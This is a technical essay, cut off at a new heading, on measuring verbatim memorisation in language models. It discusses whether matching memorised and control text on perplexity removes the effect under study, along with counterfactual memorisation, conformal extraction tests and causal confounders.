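# Whether matching memorised and control text on perplexity removes the effect of memorisation

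## Memorised text, control text and perplexity

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which is called verbatim memorisation. It matters for privacy and copyright, and it occurs in both small and large models. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a far larger model, appears to have memorised most of several books.

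To find out where in a model memorisation happens, researchers compare its activations (the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text) on memorised passages with its activations on other passages. This comparison is difficult to interpret because the model also predicts memorised passages with unusual confidence, and some of them, such as a licence notice or a list of consecutive numbers, would be easy to predict even without memorisation. Researchers can try to correct for this by choosing comparison passages of equal perplexity, which the model predicts equally well. But memorising a passage lowers its perplexity, so matching on perplexity may remove the effect they are studying.

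### Loss and perplexity

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss on a passage of N tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

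Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. Losses of 0.1, 2.0 and 3.0 nats therefore correspond to perplexities of about 1.1, 7.4 and 20. At a perplexity of 20, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. At 1.1, it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.9. For comparison, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, measured a perplexity of 10.08, or 2.3 nats, for the older model GPT-2 XL on WikiText-103, a standard benchmark.

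Loss and perplexity rank passages identically, so two passages with equal loss also have equal perplexity. When the match is only approximate, the same gap in perplexity can correspond to very different gaps in loss. One perplexity point is a loss difference of 0.65 nats between perplexities of 1.1 and 2.1, but only 0.05 nats between 20 and 21. Memorised text has low perplexity, where a fixed perplexity tolerance allows the largest differences in loss.

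### Extractable sequences

The usual test for memorisation is to give a model the opening of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable with k tokens of context if it directly follows some k-token opening in the training data and the model produces it exactly from that opening under greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at every step). They required an exact match of 50 tokens, about 25 English words. Studies of Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, often use a 32-token opening and a 32-token continuation.

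Some researchers now measure the probability of the whole continuation instead of requiring an exact match, as *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) describes. For a 50-token continuation, that probability is e raised to −50 times the loss, so the newer measure is the continuation's loss expressed as a probability.

A model may pass the extraction test on a passage even if it was not trained on that passage. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2, which had been trained on a different dataset, the same openings as GPT-Neo. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested this more directly by removing every verbatim occurrence of 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, and training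 it again. A significant fraction of the sequences remained extractable, though close variants may have stayed in the data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses comparable text from outside the training data as a baseline, and counts only probabilities above that baseline as evidence of memorisation.

### Controls, probes and interventions

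To find which of a model's activations relate to memorisation, researchers need to compare its activations on memorised passages with those on control sequences, which are passages it has not memorised. They need the comparison because every layer is active on every text and also handles grammar, topic and formatting.

Researchers can make this comparison with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to predict a label, such as whether a text is memorised. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained probes to predict a related label, whether a text had been in the training data at all. On the model Qwen2-7B, their best layer scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because a probe can succeed by picking up topic or style, they compared the probes with a classifier that had only surface statistics of the text. They also retrained the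 probes on shuffled labels to check that performance fell to chance. They distinguish information that a probe can decode from information that the model uses to produce its output, and a successful probe establishes only that the information can be decoded.

Interventions test use more directly, because the experimenter changes something inside the model and watches the output. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL (attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position). They chose heads that the model did not need for the WikiText benchmark. Of 5,540 sequences that the model had reproduced from 32-token openings, it still reproduced 473, and its benchmark perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16. When they switched off the same number of heads at random, reproduction fell further, to 330 sequences, but benchmark perplexity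 rose to 146.82. A model that can barely predict English also recites less, so an intervention must be checked for general damage on other text.

### An early comparison in GPT-Neo 125M

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, which was very small even then. The study is now dated, but later work has kept much of its design. They took 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from the Pile, the public collection of English text and code on which the model had trained. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each paragraph and let it continue with greedy decoding. The memorised set consists of the 442 paragraphs for which the model reproduced all 50 remaining tokens exactly. The 12,422 controls had at most 10 correct tokens before the first error. Both groups come from the training data, so the study compares text the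 model recited with text it had seen but did not recite.

The groups also differed in loss, which Stoehr and colleagues computed on the last 50 tokens only. They call the memorised set clearly distinct on this measure, though they plot the losses without giving group averages. The five memorised examples they list have losses from 0.26 to 1.07 nats, or perplexities of about 1.3 to 2.9. At a perplexity of 2.9, the right token typically has a probability of about a third, which is enough for greedy decoding to pick it if no other token is more likely. They add that splitting the paragraphs by loss instead of exact match would have given largely the same groups, with more computer code among the memorised ones. Memorisation and low loss are therefore nearly the same variable in this dataset.

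Three of Stoehr and colleagues' findings relate to where memorisation is located in the model. One concerns gradients, which measure how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. For every component of the model's 12 layers, they took the largest absolute gradient and averaged it over 50 paragraphs per group. They did the same for partly memorised paragraphs. The shares in the last column are calculated from their totals for each layer.

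| Correct tokens before the first error | Sum of gradient scores | Share in the lower six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 (controls) | 53.01 | 29% |
| 11–29 | 27.14 | 40% |
| 30–49 | 14.30 | 54% |
| 50 (memorised) | 9.71 | 59% |

Memorised paragraphs have smaller gradients than the controls in every layer, but a larger share of their total gradient is in the lower layers. The paper's abstract describes this larger share as larger gradients.

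They also singled out one attention head, head 2 in layer 1, which stood out when they computed gradients for an objective that combined raising the loss on a memorised paragraph with keeping the model's output on controls unchanged. Across 1,000 paragraphs, the head's attention to tokens correlated at −0.97 with how common the tokens were, so it attends mainly to rare words. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking it up. They then fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients under the combined objective. The average exact match on memorised paragraphs fell from 50 tokens to 26.75, while controls kept 45.84 of the 50 tokens that the model had originally produced. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% of weights only reduced the match on memorised paragraphs to 49.80 tokens.

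Finally, they replaced single tokens in the opening with random ones. This reduced the exact match by an average of 12.19 tokens for memorised paragraphs and 33.12 for controls.

### What confident prediction could explain

The difference in gradient size is the easiest to explain without memorisation. At each position, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's output score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Its magnitude is 0.1 when p is 0.9, and about 0.86 when p is 0.135, the typical probability at a loss of 2.0. Text that a model predicts confidently therefore tends to produce small gradients, whether the model memorised it or inferred it from a pattern. Stoehr and colleagues give much the same reason and did not find the difference surprising.

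Resistance to changed tokens could have a similar origin. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the two highest output scores in Pythia-2.8B and found an average of 8.79 on memorised text and 2.01 on controls. A gap of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the second, while a gap of 2.01 makes it about seven times as probable. Changing tokens in the opening alters the output only if another token then scores higher than the original top token. A predictable passage that the model had never seen could also have a large gap.

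The shift towards lower layers is harder to dismiss, because the shares would have stayed the same if confidence merely shrank all gradients in proportion, and they doubled. Still, predictable text may rely on different layers from difficult text, and *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) offers some evidence that it does. They trained image-style classifiers on the attention patterns of Pythia models and found that extractable sequences fall best into two groups. In the group they call "guess", most of the continuation follows from the opening, for instance through repetition. They call the rest "recall". Lower layers mattered most for the guessed sequences and the highest layers for the recalled ones. They also found that 54% of the samples in the dataset of Stoehr and colleagues were code, and attributed the low-layer result largely to code's regular syntax. Their evidence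 is indirect, since they interpreted a classifier and did not alter the model. Even so, predictability probably produced some of the 2024 pattern.

The same doubt applies to the attention head and the fine-tuning. The combined objective preserves the model's output on controls, which the model predicts poorly. It does not separate weights that store a particular paragraph from weights that support confident continuation in general. The study did not include passages that were easy to predict but unmemorised, which would have helped to tell the two apart.

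If researchers do not match the two groups on perplexity, a difference in activations may only reflect how predictable the text is. But matching on the studied model's perplexity equalises a quantity that memorisation itself has lowered, so it may remove some or all of the effect. This conflict is clearest when memorisation is defined as the probability of the continuation, because a control with the same continuation loss and length then counts as equally memorised.

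The problem persists in studies of models other than GPT-Neo. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (October 2026) drew their controls from sequences that the model did not reproduce exactly, and left a comparison with controls "matched for predictability" to future work. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, grouped memorised and control sequences by how often each occurred in the training data, but did not control for loss. In Pythia-1B, the groups' loss curves separated within the first 1% of training.

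### Which text, and which model

"Match on perplexity" is an incomplete instruction, because it leaves open which tokens to count. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, computed perplexity separately for the 32-token opening, the 32-token continuation and the full 64 tokens. In their regression models, predictable continuations went with memorisation throughout. Unpredictable openings did as well, except for sequences built on a repeating or counting pattern. Their explanation is that an unusual opening often occurs only before one particular continuation and so works as a unique index to it. (Their introduction is less consistent on this point, and describes low-perplexity openings as an aid to memorising heavily duplicated text.)

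Perplexity over the full sequence can hide this contrast. Suppose a memorised passage has a loss of 3.0 on its opening and 0.1 on a continuation of equal length. Its overall loss is 1.55, which is a perplexity of 4.7. A control with a loss of 1.55 throughout has the same overall perplexity, but its continuation has a perplexity of 4.7 while the memorised continuation has a perplexity of 1.1. Researchers who take measurements during the continuation would still be comparing confident prediction with much less confident prediction.

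Researchers must also decide which model to use to measure perplexity. Final perplexity comes from the studied model after all its training. Pre-exposure perplexity comes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the same model, made before it was first trained on the passage. Reference-model perplexity comes from a different model, ideally one that was never trained on the passage. Papers often call all three "perplexity", which can make their results seem to conflict. Prashanth and colleagues use the trained model's own perplexity and find that low-perplexity sequences are far more likely to be memorised. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a reference model's perplexity and starts from the opposite expectation, that high-perplexity sequences are easier to memorise because surprising text produces larger gradients in training. Both can be true of the same passage if it was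 surprising at first and training on it then lowered its perplexity.

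## How much of a low perplexity comes from memorisation

To find out how much of a passage's low perplexity comes from memorisation, we need to estimate what its loss would have been if the model had never trained on it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduces a measure based on this idea, called counterfactual memorisation.

### Models trained with and without a document

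For a document x, the measure is a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = mean performance on x of models trained with x − mean performance on x of models trained without x

Zhang and colleagues measured performance as per-token accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is the correct token, given the true preceding text. For each of three datasets (news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia), they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 small models of 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given document and about 300 had not, so the same models could be used to score every document.

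One news report in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models that were not. Formulaic articles about stock options, which differ little except in company and prices, scored about 0.04. Easy documents generally scored low because models predicted them well whether or not they had trained on them. The hardest documents also scored low, because even models trained on them could not learn them. Documents of intermediate difficulty scored highest. These models made 60 passes over their data and began to overfit after about five, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for a large model that sees most documents once or a few times.

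The measure removes one document at a time and leaves its near-duplicates in place. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). A licence notice that appears on 10,000 web pages would score close to zero even if every model could reproduce it word for word, because models trained without one copy would still have been trained on the others. Measuring how much of the notice's low perplexity comes from training on it would require removing every copy.

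### The same comparison in loss

Accuracy is a coarse measure for text that a model already predicts well. Suppose that training raises the probability of a correct token from 0.5 to 0.99, and that the token was already the model's top prediction. Accuracy stays the same, while the loss at that position falls from 0.69 to 0.01 nats.

When loss replaces accuracy, the subtraction runs the other way, because a lower loss is better. Let L1 be the final loss, which the model gives a sequence after all its training. Let L0 be the unexposed loss, which the same model would have given the sequence if it had never trained on any copy of it. The memorisation gain M is the fall in loss that training on the sequence caused:

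M = L0 − L1, and therefore L1 = L0 − M

In terms of perplexity, the final value equals the unexposed value multiplied by e to the power −M. A gain of 2.3 nats divides perplexity by ten. Three invented passages show how the terms can combine:

| Invented passage | L0 | M | L1 | Perplexity without and with training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of consecutive numbers | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.3 and 1.2 |
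| Paragraph from a much-copied novel | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 20.1 and 1.2 |
| News report that appeared once | 3.00 | 0.05 | 2.95 | 20.1 and 19.1 |

The number list and the novel have the same final perplexity, although training lowered the loss on the novel 56 times as much as the loss on the list. Matching the two texts on L1 makes the difference between L0 and M the same for both, but L0 and M themselves can still differ.

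Loss cannot fall below zero, so M cannot exceed L0. Text that was predictable from the start leaves little room for improvement, which is also why easy documents scored low on the accuracy measure.

The equation describes one model and its counterfactual twin, an imagined copy with the same starting weights and data order that was never trained on the sequence. It is true by definition for a single pair, but the difference is hard to interpret because removing a sequence alters every later training update, and part of the change in loss is chance. Zhang and colleagues judged the signal from one pair too weak to use and averaged over many models instead, and the equation holds for such averages too. Document rankings from separate groups of models agreed closely only when each group had about 100 models. *TRAP* (2026) compares a model with a reference model trained on the other half of the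 data, and describes the comparison from one such pair as an unbiased but noisy estimate of the effect of including a sample.

Researchers can compute L1 by running the trained model once on the sequence. L0 requires retraining without the sequence, or a substitute such as an earlier checkpoint or a different model. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between measures of recollection, which need only the trained model's loss on a string, and counterfactual measures, which need a model trained without that string. Most studies of activations have had only L1 available.

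### Duplicated text

Early evidence that exposure to a text lowers a model's loss on it came from work on duplicates. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 61,000 times in C4, a standard collection of web pages. They trained models of 110 million and 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. When a text occurred in both the training data and the validation data (text set aside for testing), they deleted only the training copy.

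Training models on both the original and the deduplicated data gave something close to a counterfactual comparison. On validation text with no duplicates, the 110-million-parameter models had similar perplexity whichever dataset they were trained on. On validation text that also occurred in the original training data, the models trained on deduplicated data had clearly higher perplexity. Larger models followed the same pattern. Both sets of models were tested on the same text, so its inherent predictability cannot explain the gap. The comparison is imperfect because deduplication also changed the rest of the training data and may have missed looser variants of the duplicated text.

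Lee and colleagues also measured perplexity in existing models. Transformer-XL, trained on a benchmark of news sentences, had a perplexity of 10.11 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.58 on unique ones, a gap of 0.85 nats. This is weaker evidence than the C4 experiment because the two sets contain different sentences. Sentences that recur on many websites may be easier to predict even without memorisation, so the gap may combine a difference in M with a difference in L0.

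Deduplication also reduced copying. After one pass over the original C4, 1.9% of the tokens that the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated without a prompt were in stretches of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. With the deduplicated data, the figure was between 0.1% and 0.2%.

### Adding new text to a model's training

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training a Pythia model twice from the same checkpoint. The control model continued on the original data. The treatment model saw the same data in the same order, except that new sequences replaced some of the examples at regular intervals. Any difference between the two models on those sequences therefore comes from the inserted text, apart from chance.

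The new text consisted of 100 sequences of 256 tokens, taken from Wikipedia, BBC News, GitHub, scientific papers and quotations from novels. The source documents all appeared after the Pile's cutoff date, and Huang and colleagues checked that no sequence shared more than 50 characters with the Pile. They also randomly shuffled the tokens in each sequence to make a second version with almost no predictable structure.

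To measure memorisation, they prompted the models with excerpts of 8 to 64 tokens and recorded the longest stretch of the true continuation that a model reproduced. They ran the experiment from checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps, with models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches. The larger model also memorised more, even though it had seen each sequence 20 times, compared with 40 for the smaller model.

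#### Repetition

Seeing a sequence once in training did little to help models recite it. Huang and colleagues inserted a sequence into one batch, then trained models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps. With 128 examples in the batch, the larger model reproduced about 12 tokens of original text at its peak. For shuffled text, the models reproduced about 5 tokens at every batch size. The original Pythia training used a learning rate about half as high and batches of 1,024 examples, which would dilute one sequence further. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model of this size is extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary sequence verbatim from one exposure. This may not hold for today's largest models, which are far bigger, because memorisation increases with size.

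The same pattern appeared in text that Pythia had memorised during its ordinary training. In a sample of sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, which is about 20 appearances in the deduplicated Pile.

#### Original and shuffled text

The models memorised longer stretches of original text than of shuffled text, except for the 2.8-billion-parameter model continued from step 10,000. This is evidence against the idea that a model recites a passage mainly by recognising its rare and surprising token combinations, since shuffled text has many of them.

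Huang and colleagues add that perplexity fell faster during training on the shuffled sequences that the model memorised than on the original ones. This is compatible with the longer recitations of original text, because recitation depends on L1, whereas the fall in perplexity reflects M. As an illustration, if an original passage starts at a loss of 2.5 nats and a shuffled one at 8, reaching a final loss of 0.3 requires gains of 2.2 and 7.7 respectively. The shuffled passage can gain more from training and still be further from exact reproduction. A sequence can therefore become extractable through a large M, a low L0, or a moderate M combined with a moderately low L0.

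#### Predictable tokens inside memorised passages

The same mixture occurs within a single passage. Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens from 120 sequences that a 160-million-parameter treatment model had memorised. The control model, which had never seen the sequences, also predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly. The passage's M is an average over all its tokens, so most of it may come from the tokens that the control model could not guess.

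Their interventions support the same conclusion. In one experiment, they replaced the model's internal state at a prompt token with the state from a random text and checked whether the next memorised token changed. Many tokens did not depend on the prompt in this way. On the Stanford AI Lab blog, Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the first Harry Potter book's opening sentence, which ends with "thank you very much". The word "thank" depends on the Dursleys' name in the prompt, but "much" depends only on "thank" and "very", and almost any language model would complete that phrase.

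In another experiment, they copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model, leaving out the 25% of tokens that the control model already predicted. Copying the state at the last layer made the control model produce the next memorised token in 85% of cases. Copying a state from any one layer almost never produced four memorised tokens in a row, so no single state held the whole continuation.

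Huang and colleagues then tested whether reciting the sequence required the treatment model's weights. For a given layer, they fed the treatment model's input into the control model's own attention or feed-forward component (the two kinds of component in each layer). In most layers, this preserved more than half of the effect of copying the treatment model's output for that component, even though the control model had never been trained on the sequence. The figure fell to about 30% for attention in layers 1 and 4 and for the feed-forward components in layers 1 and 3. Huang and colleagues think these components probably store memorised information. This gives some support to the lower-layer pattern that Stoehr and colleagues reported, and the experiment had already excluded the tokens the control model could guess.

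### Low loss without memorisation

Huang and colleagues also looked for sequences that seemed memorised but were not. They inspected by hand the 6% of memorised sequences that appeared to be rare in the training data, and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Share | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Fills in a standard form, usually with details given in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Reproduces a text that also exists with other spacing, punctuation or wording |
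| Induction | 17% | Continues a pattern, such as a number sequence or a repetition |
| Composition | 8% | Combines common phrases by a rule that the prompt makes clear |

The percentages describe only this rare-looking 6%, so they do not mean that half of all apparent memorisation is template text. The four types also differ in what they imply about M. A number sequence has a low L0 because the model can continue the pattern without having seen that sequence. The variations include a Bible passage and a rule of evidence, which the model may well have memorised from many slightly different copies that an exact search did not count. M could be large for these passages once all the copies are included. Templates could have a low L0 or a large M, depending on whether learning the template counts as memorising the text.

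In a clear example from the blog post, Pythia 6.9B completes a list of medical abbreviations by spelling out the older names of two liver enzymes. The exact sequence occurs once in the training data, and the model passes the usual extraction test on it. But a checkpoint saved before the model reached that sequence already produced the same completion. The model had learned the names from other medical text, so L0 was low and the single exposure added little.

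Models also often assign high probability to text they generate themselves. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, gave Pythia 6.9B short excerpts from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics. They then searched the Pile for every window of six consecutive tokens in the model's continuations where each token had a probability of at least 0.9. They say 30% to 60% of these windows had no match, but in their detailed results the share without a match runs from 33% for drugs to 75% for nuclear physics, and is 59% across all 4,701 windows.

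The 59% figure is rough for several reasons. The search index split text into tokens differently from Pythia, so the search may have missed some true matches. About a fifth of the windows partly repeated the prompt, and a model can copy from its prompt with high confidence without having memorised the text. Wuhrmann and colleagues also calculated probabilities at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which raises the probability of the most likely token. If only one other token is plausible, a probability of 0.9 at that temperature corresponds to about 0.82 in the unmodified model.

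A match is poor evidence of memorisation when the window has only six tokens. Half of the windows about drugs matched text that occurs very often in the Pile, and many of these are probably stock phrases. The study establishes that Pythia often writes, with high confidence, short stretches that it could not have copied exactly from its training data, but it cannot show how much of the low perplexity is due to memorisation.

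### A baseline from newer Wikipedia articles

Measuring how much of a low perplexity comes from memorisation requires comparing text from the training data with similar text from outside it. Cooper and colleagues did this in July 2026 with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and let it continue with greedy decoding.

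The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive floor, calculated from the controls, was 1.84%. A researcher who tested only training passages would have attributed the full 7.54% to memorisation. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The model reproduced only one control at that length, and that control contained text from before the cutoff.

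#### The conformal test

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or no for each passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore also calculated the probability that the model would generate the true continuation when sampling from its 40 most likely tokens at each step. They turned these probabilities into a decision with a conformal test, a statistical method that ranks a new case among known ones:

1. Choose the passages to test, and select N controls in the same way from text that the model has not seen. They should have the same source, format and length.
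2. Calculate the same score for every passage and control, here the probability of the true continuation.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, multiply it by N + 1 and round down to get a rank K. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, K is 5.
4. Take the K-th highest control score as the threshold.
5. Count a passage as memorised only if its score is above the threshold.

The guarantee holds because an unseen passage of the same kind as the controls would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places when ranked with them. Its chance of landing in the top K would therefore be K/(N + 1), which is 5/5,001 in this example.

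This rate is an average over possible sets of controls. For 95% of such sets, the true rate would be between 0.03% and 0.20%. A passage below the threshold may still be memorised, because the test limits only false positives.

The thresholds for the two lengths were very different. The table also converts them to loss per token, using the relation between continuation probability and loss:

| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | 10-token continuation | 50-token continuation |
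|---|---|---|
| Exact reproduction of training passages | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Threshold as loss per token | 0.005 nats | 0.23 nats |
| Share of training passages above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

A loss of 0.1 nats is therefore evidence of memorisation over 50 tokens but not over 10, because many unseen passages have 10 easy tokens in a row and very few have 50. The last row also reverses the order of the first. The longer continuations are reproduced exactly much less often, but more of them are too probable for general predictability to explain.

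#### Contaminated controls

The test depends on the controls being unseen. A 2024 date does not ensure this, because new articles often reuse old text. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Ten of the 12 were among the highest-scoring controls, so they raised the threshold and hid real memorisation. At the strictest setting, the threshold is the highest control score, so one contaminated control can determine the result. Removing the 12 raised the estimated rate of memorisation at this setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. The 50-token threshold in the table comes from the uncleaned controls, so it is probably too high too.

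A poor match between the groups can cause the opposite error. If articles from 2024 are harder to predict than older ones, perhaps because they describe events that are not in the model's training data, the threshold will be too low and the test will count too many passages as memorised.

#### Different thresholds for different text

Cooper and colleagues also compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. They again removed reused text from these controls, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" quoted in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. In each control book, the most probable 50-token stretch of the remaining prose had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. That corresponds to a loss of roughly 1.0 to 1.2 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 2.6 to 3.5.

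By this standard, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* showed evidence of memorisation, while only one stretch of *Killer Instinct* exceeded the threshold. Each threshold is the highest value in one control book, with no guaranteed false-positive rate. Even so, a perplexity of 2.5 over 50 tokens would be very unusual for unseen prose in a novel, though it would be ordinary for a table or a list of file names.

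Neither experiment measures L0 for an individual passage. The controls show how predictable such text usually is, but a particular passage may be much easier or harder than its group. For example, a Wikipedia entry that is mostly a standard table could exceed the threshold with a small M, while a difficult passage could stay below it despite a large M.

### Why neither simple reading of perplexity works

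Researchers who treat perplexity as a property of the text, like its length or topic, implicitly assume that M is zero or equal in the groups they compare. The experiments of Lee and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues show that this assumption doesn't hold in general, because the same text had different perplexity in models that differed in whether, or how often, they had trained on it. Researchers also selected the memorised text because of M.

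Treating low perplexity as memorisation makes the opposite mistake of assuming that L0 is the same for every passage, so that all differences in L1 come from M. The enzyme names, the number sequences and the 2024 Wikipedia passages that OLMo completed correctly are counterexamples.

The balance between L0 and M depends on the material. For long stretches of distinctive prose, unseen text almost never reaches the perplexity of a recited passage, so most of the reduction in perplexity probably comes from memorisation. For code, templates and short continuations, much of the reduction may have other causes. This matters for the dataset of Stoehr and colleagues because more than half of it was code. When L1 is close to zero, M is almost equal to L0, so the memorisation gain depends on how predictable the passage would have been without training on it, which nobody can work out from the final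 model's perplexity.

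## Which variables are confounders and which are consequences of memorisation

Besides perplexity, researchers can match memorised and control text on length, topic, rare words or the number of copies in the training data. Matching on some of these variables removes bias but matching on others introduces it, so researchers need to work out which variables cause memorisation and which result from it. They can use a causal graph to make their assumptions about this explicit.

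### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that a change in A can directly change B. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) notes that missing arrows matter even more, because leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no direct effect. The treatment is the cause under study, and the outcome is the result that researchers measure.

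A confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (Detommaso, Brückner and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of raincoats and wet streets, which tend to occur together because rain causes both. Putting on a raincoat does not wet the street, and comparing only days with equal rainfall removes the misleading association.

A mediator lies on the path from the treatment to the outcome. For example, watering a plant makes the soil moist, which makes the plant grow. If a gardener compared watered and unwatered plants in equally moist soil, watering would appear to have no effect.

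A collider is a common effect of two variables. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. These faults may be unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. Looking only at cars that won't start therefore creates an association between the two faults.

A descendant of the outcome is anything the outcome affects, directly or through other variables. For example, training makes runners faster, and fast runners win medals, so if the outcome is speed, winning a medal is a descendant of it. Medal winners are all fast, so a study of medal winners alone would underestimate how much training helps.

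Mistakes of this kind occur in real research. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) discusses the finding that babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, except among babies with low birth weight, where the pattern reverses. Smoking probably does not protect these babies. Birth weight is a collider, because smoking, malnutrition and birth defects all lower it. If a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, something other than smoking must have caused it, and that cause may be more dangerous.

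#### The back-door rule

A back-door path connects the treatment to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the treatment, such as raincoat ← rain → wet street. Under the back-door rule, adjusting for a set of variables Z gives the total effect of the treatment if:

1. Z contains nothing that the treatment affects.
2. Z blocks every back-door path.

Adjusting for a confounder blocks the path that runs through it. A collider blocks its path by default, and adjusting for the collider or one of its descendants opens the path. If Z meets both conditions and the treatment is either present or absent, the average effect is:

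effect = Σ P(z) × (mean outcome with treatment at z − mean outcome without treatment at z)

Matching works on the same principle, since it compares treated and untreated cases with similar values of z.

The first condition exists because adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it, and adjusting for a descendant of a mediator removes some of that part. Adjusting for a descendant of the outcome selects cases by their results, as in the study of medal winners. Cinelli and colleagues also describe variables that come after the treatment and are harmless to adjust for, and variables that come before it and cause bias when adjusted for, so timing alone does not determine whether to adjust for a variable.

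### The graph for a memorised passage

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, describe memorisation in these terms, with training on a text as the treatment and the text's log-probability as the outcome. Studies that look for memorisation inside a model have the same treatment but a different outcome, the activations. The main arrows are:

number of exposures → what the weights store ← intrinsic predictability

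what the weights store → activations ← text

activations → output probabilities → final perplexity

L0 measures intrinsic predictability, which is how easily the model would predict the passage if it had not been trained on it. Intrinsic predictability affects the activations directly, because a list of consecutive numbers produces different activations from a paragraph of a novel whether or not the model has memorised either. The type of text influences both predictability and exposure. Licence notices, for example, are formulaic and widely copied.

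The arrows in the last line follow the order of computation. The model computes activations from the text and its weights, then output probabilities from the activations, and researchers calculate perplexity from those probabilities. Final perplexity is therefore a descendant of the activations that researchers compare, so it cannot mediate memorisation's effect on them.

For a study of the middle layers, final perplexity is also a collider. Training on a passage may change weights in later layers, which lowers the loss without affecting middle-layer activations. Suppose memorisation changes only layer 10 of a model, and a researcher studying layer 5 matches memorised passages with controls at a final loss of 0.2 nats. The controls must be easy text, while the memorised passages may be difficult text that layer 10 has learned to complete. Layer 5 activations will differ between the groups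 because one contains harder text, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that layer 5 stores the memorised passages.

Cinelli and colleagues note that adjusting for a descendant of the outcome can still give a valid test of whether an effect is exactly zero. This exception requires the treatment to affect the descendant only through the outcome, so it does not apply when later layers also contribute to memorisation. Matching on final perplexity can therefore create a difference in activations as well as hide one.

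### Whether predictability affects memorisation

Predictability is a confounder only if it affects memorisation as well as activations. Natural text is poor evidence of an effect on memorisation, because predictable passages tend to appear more often in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that it is difficult to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because the sentence was simple or because it was repeated.

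#### An experiment with inserted text

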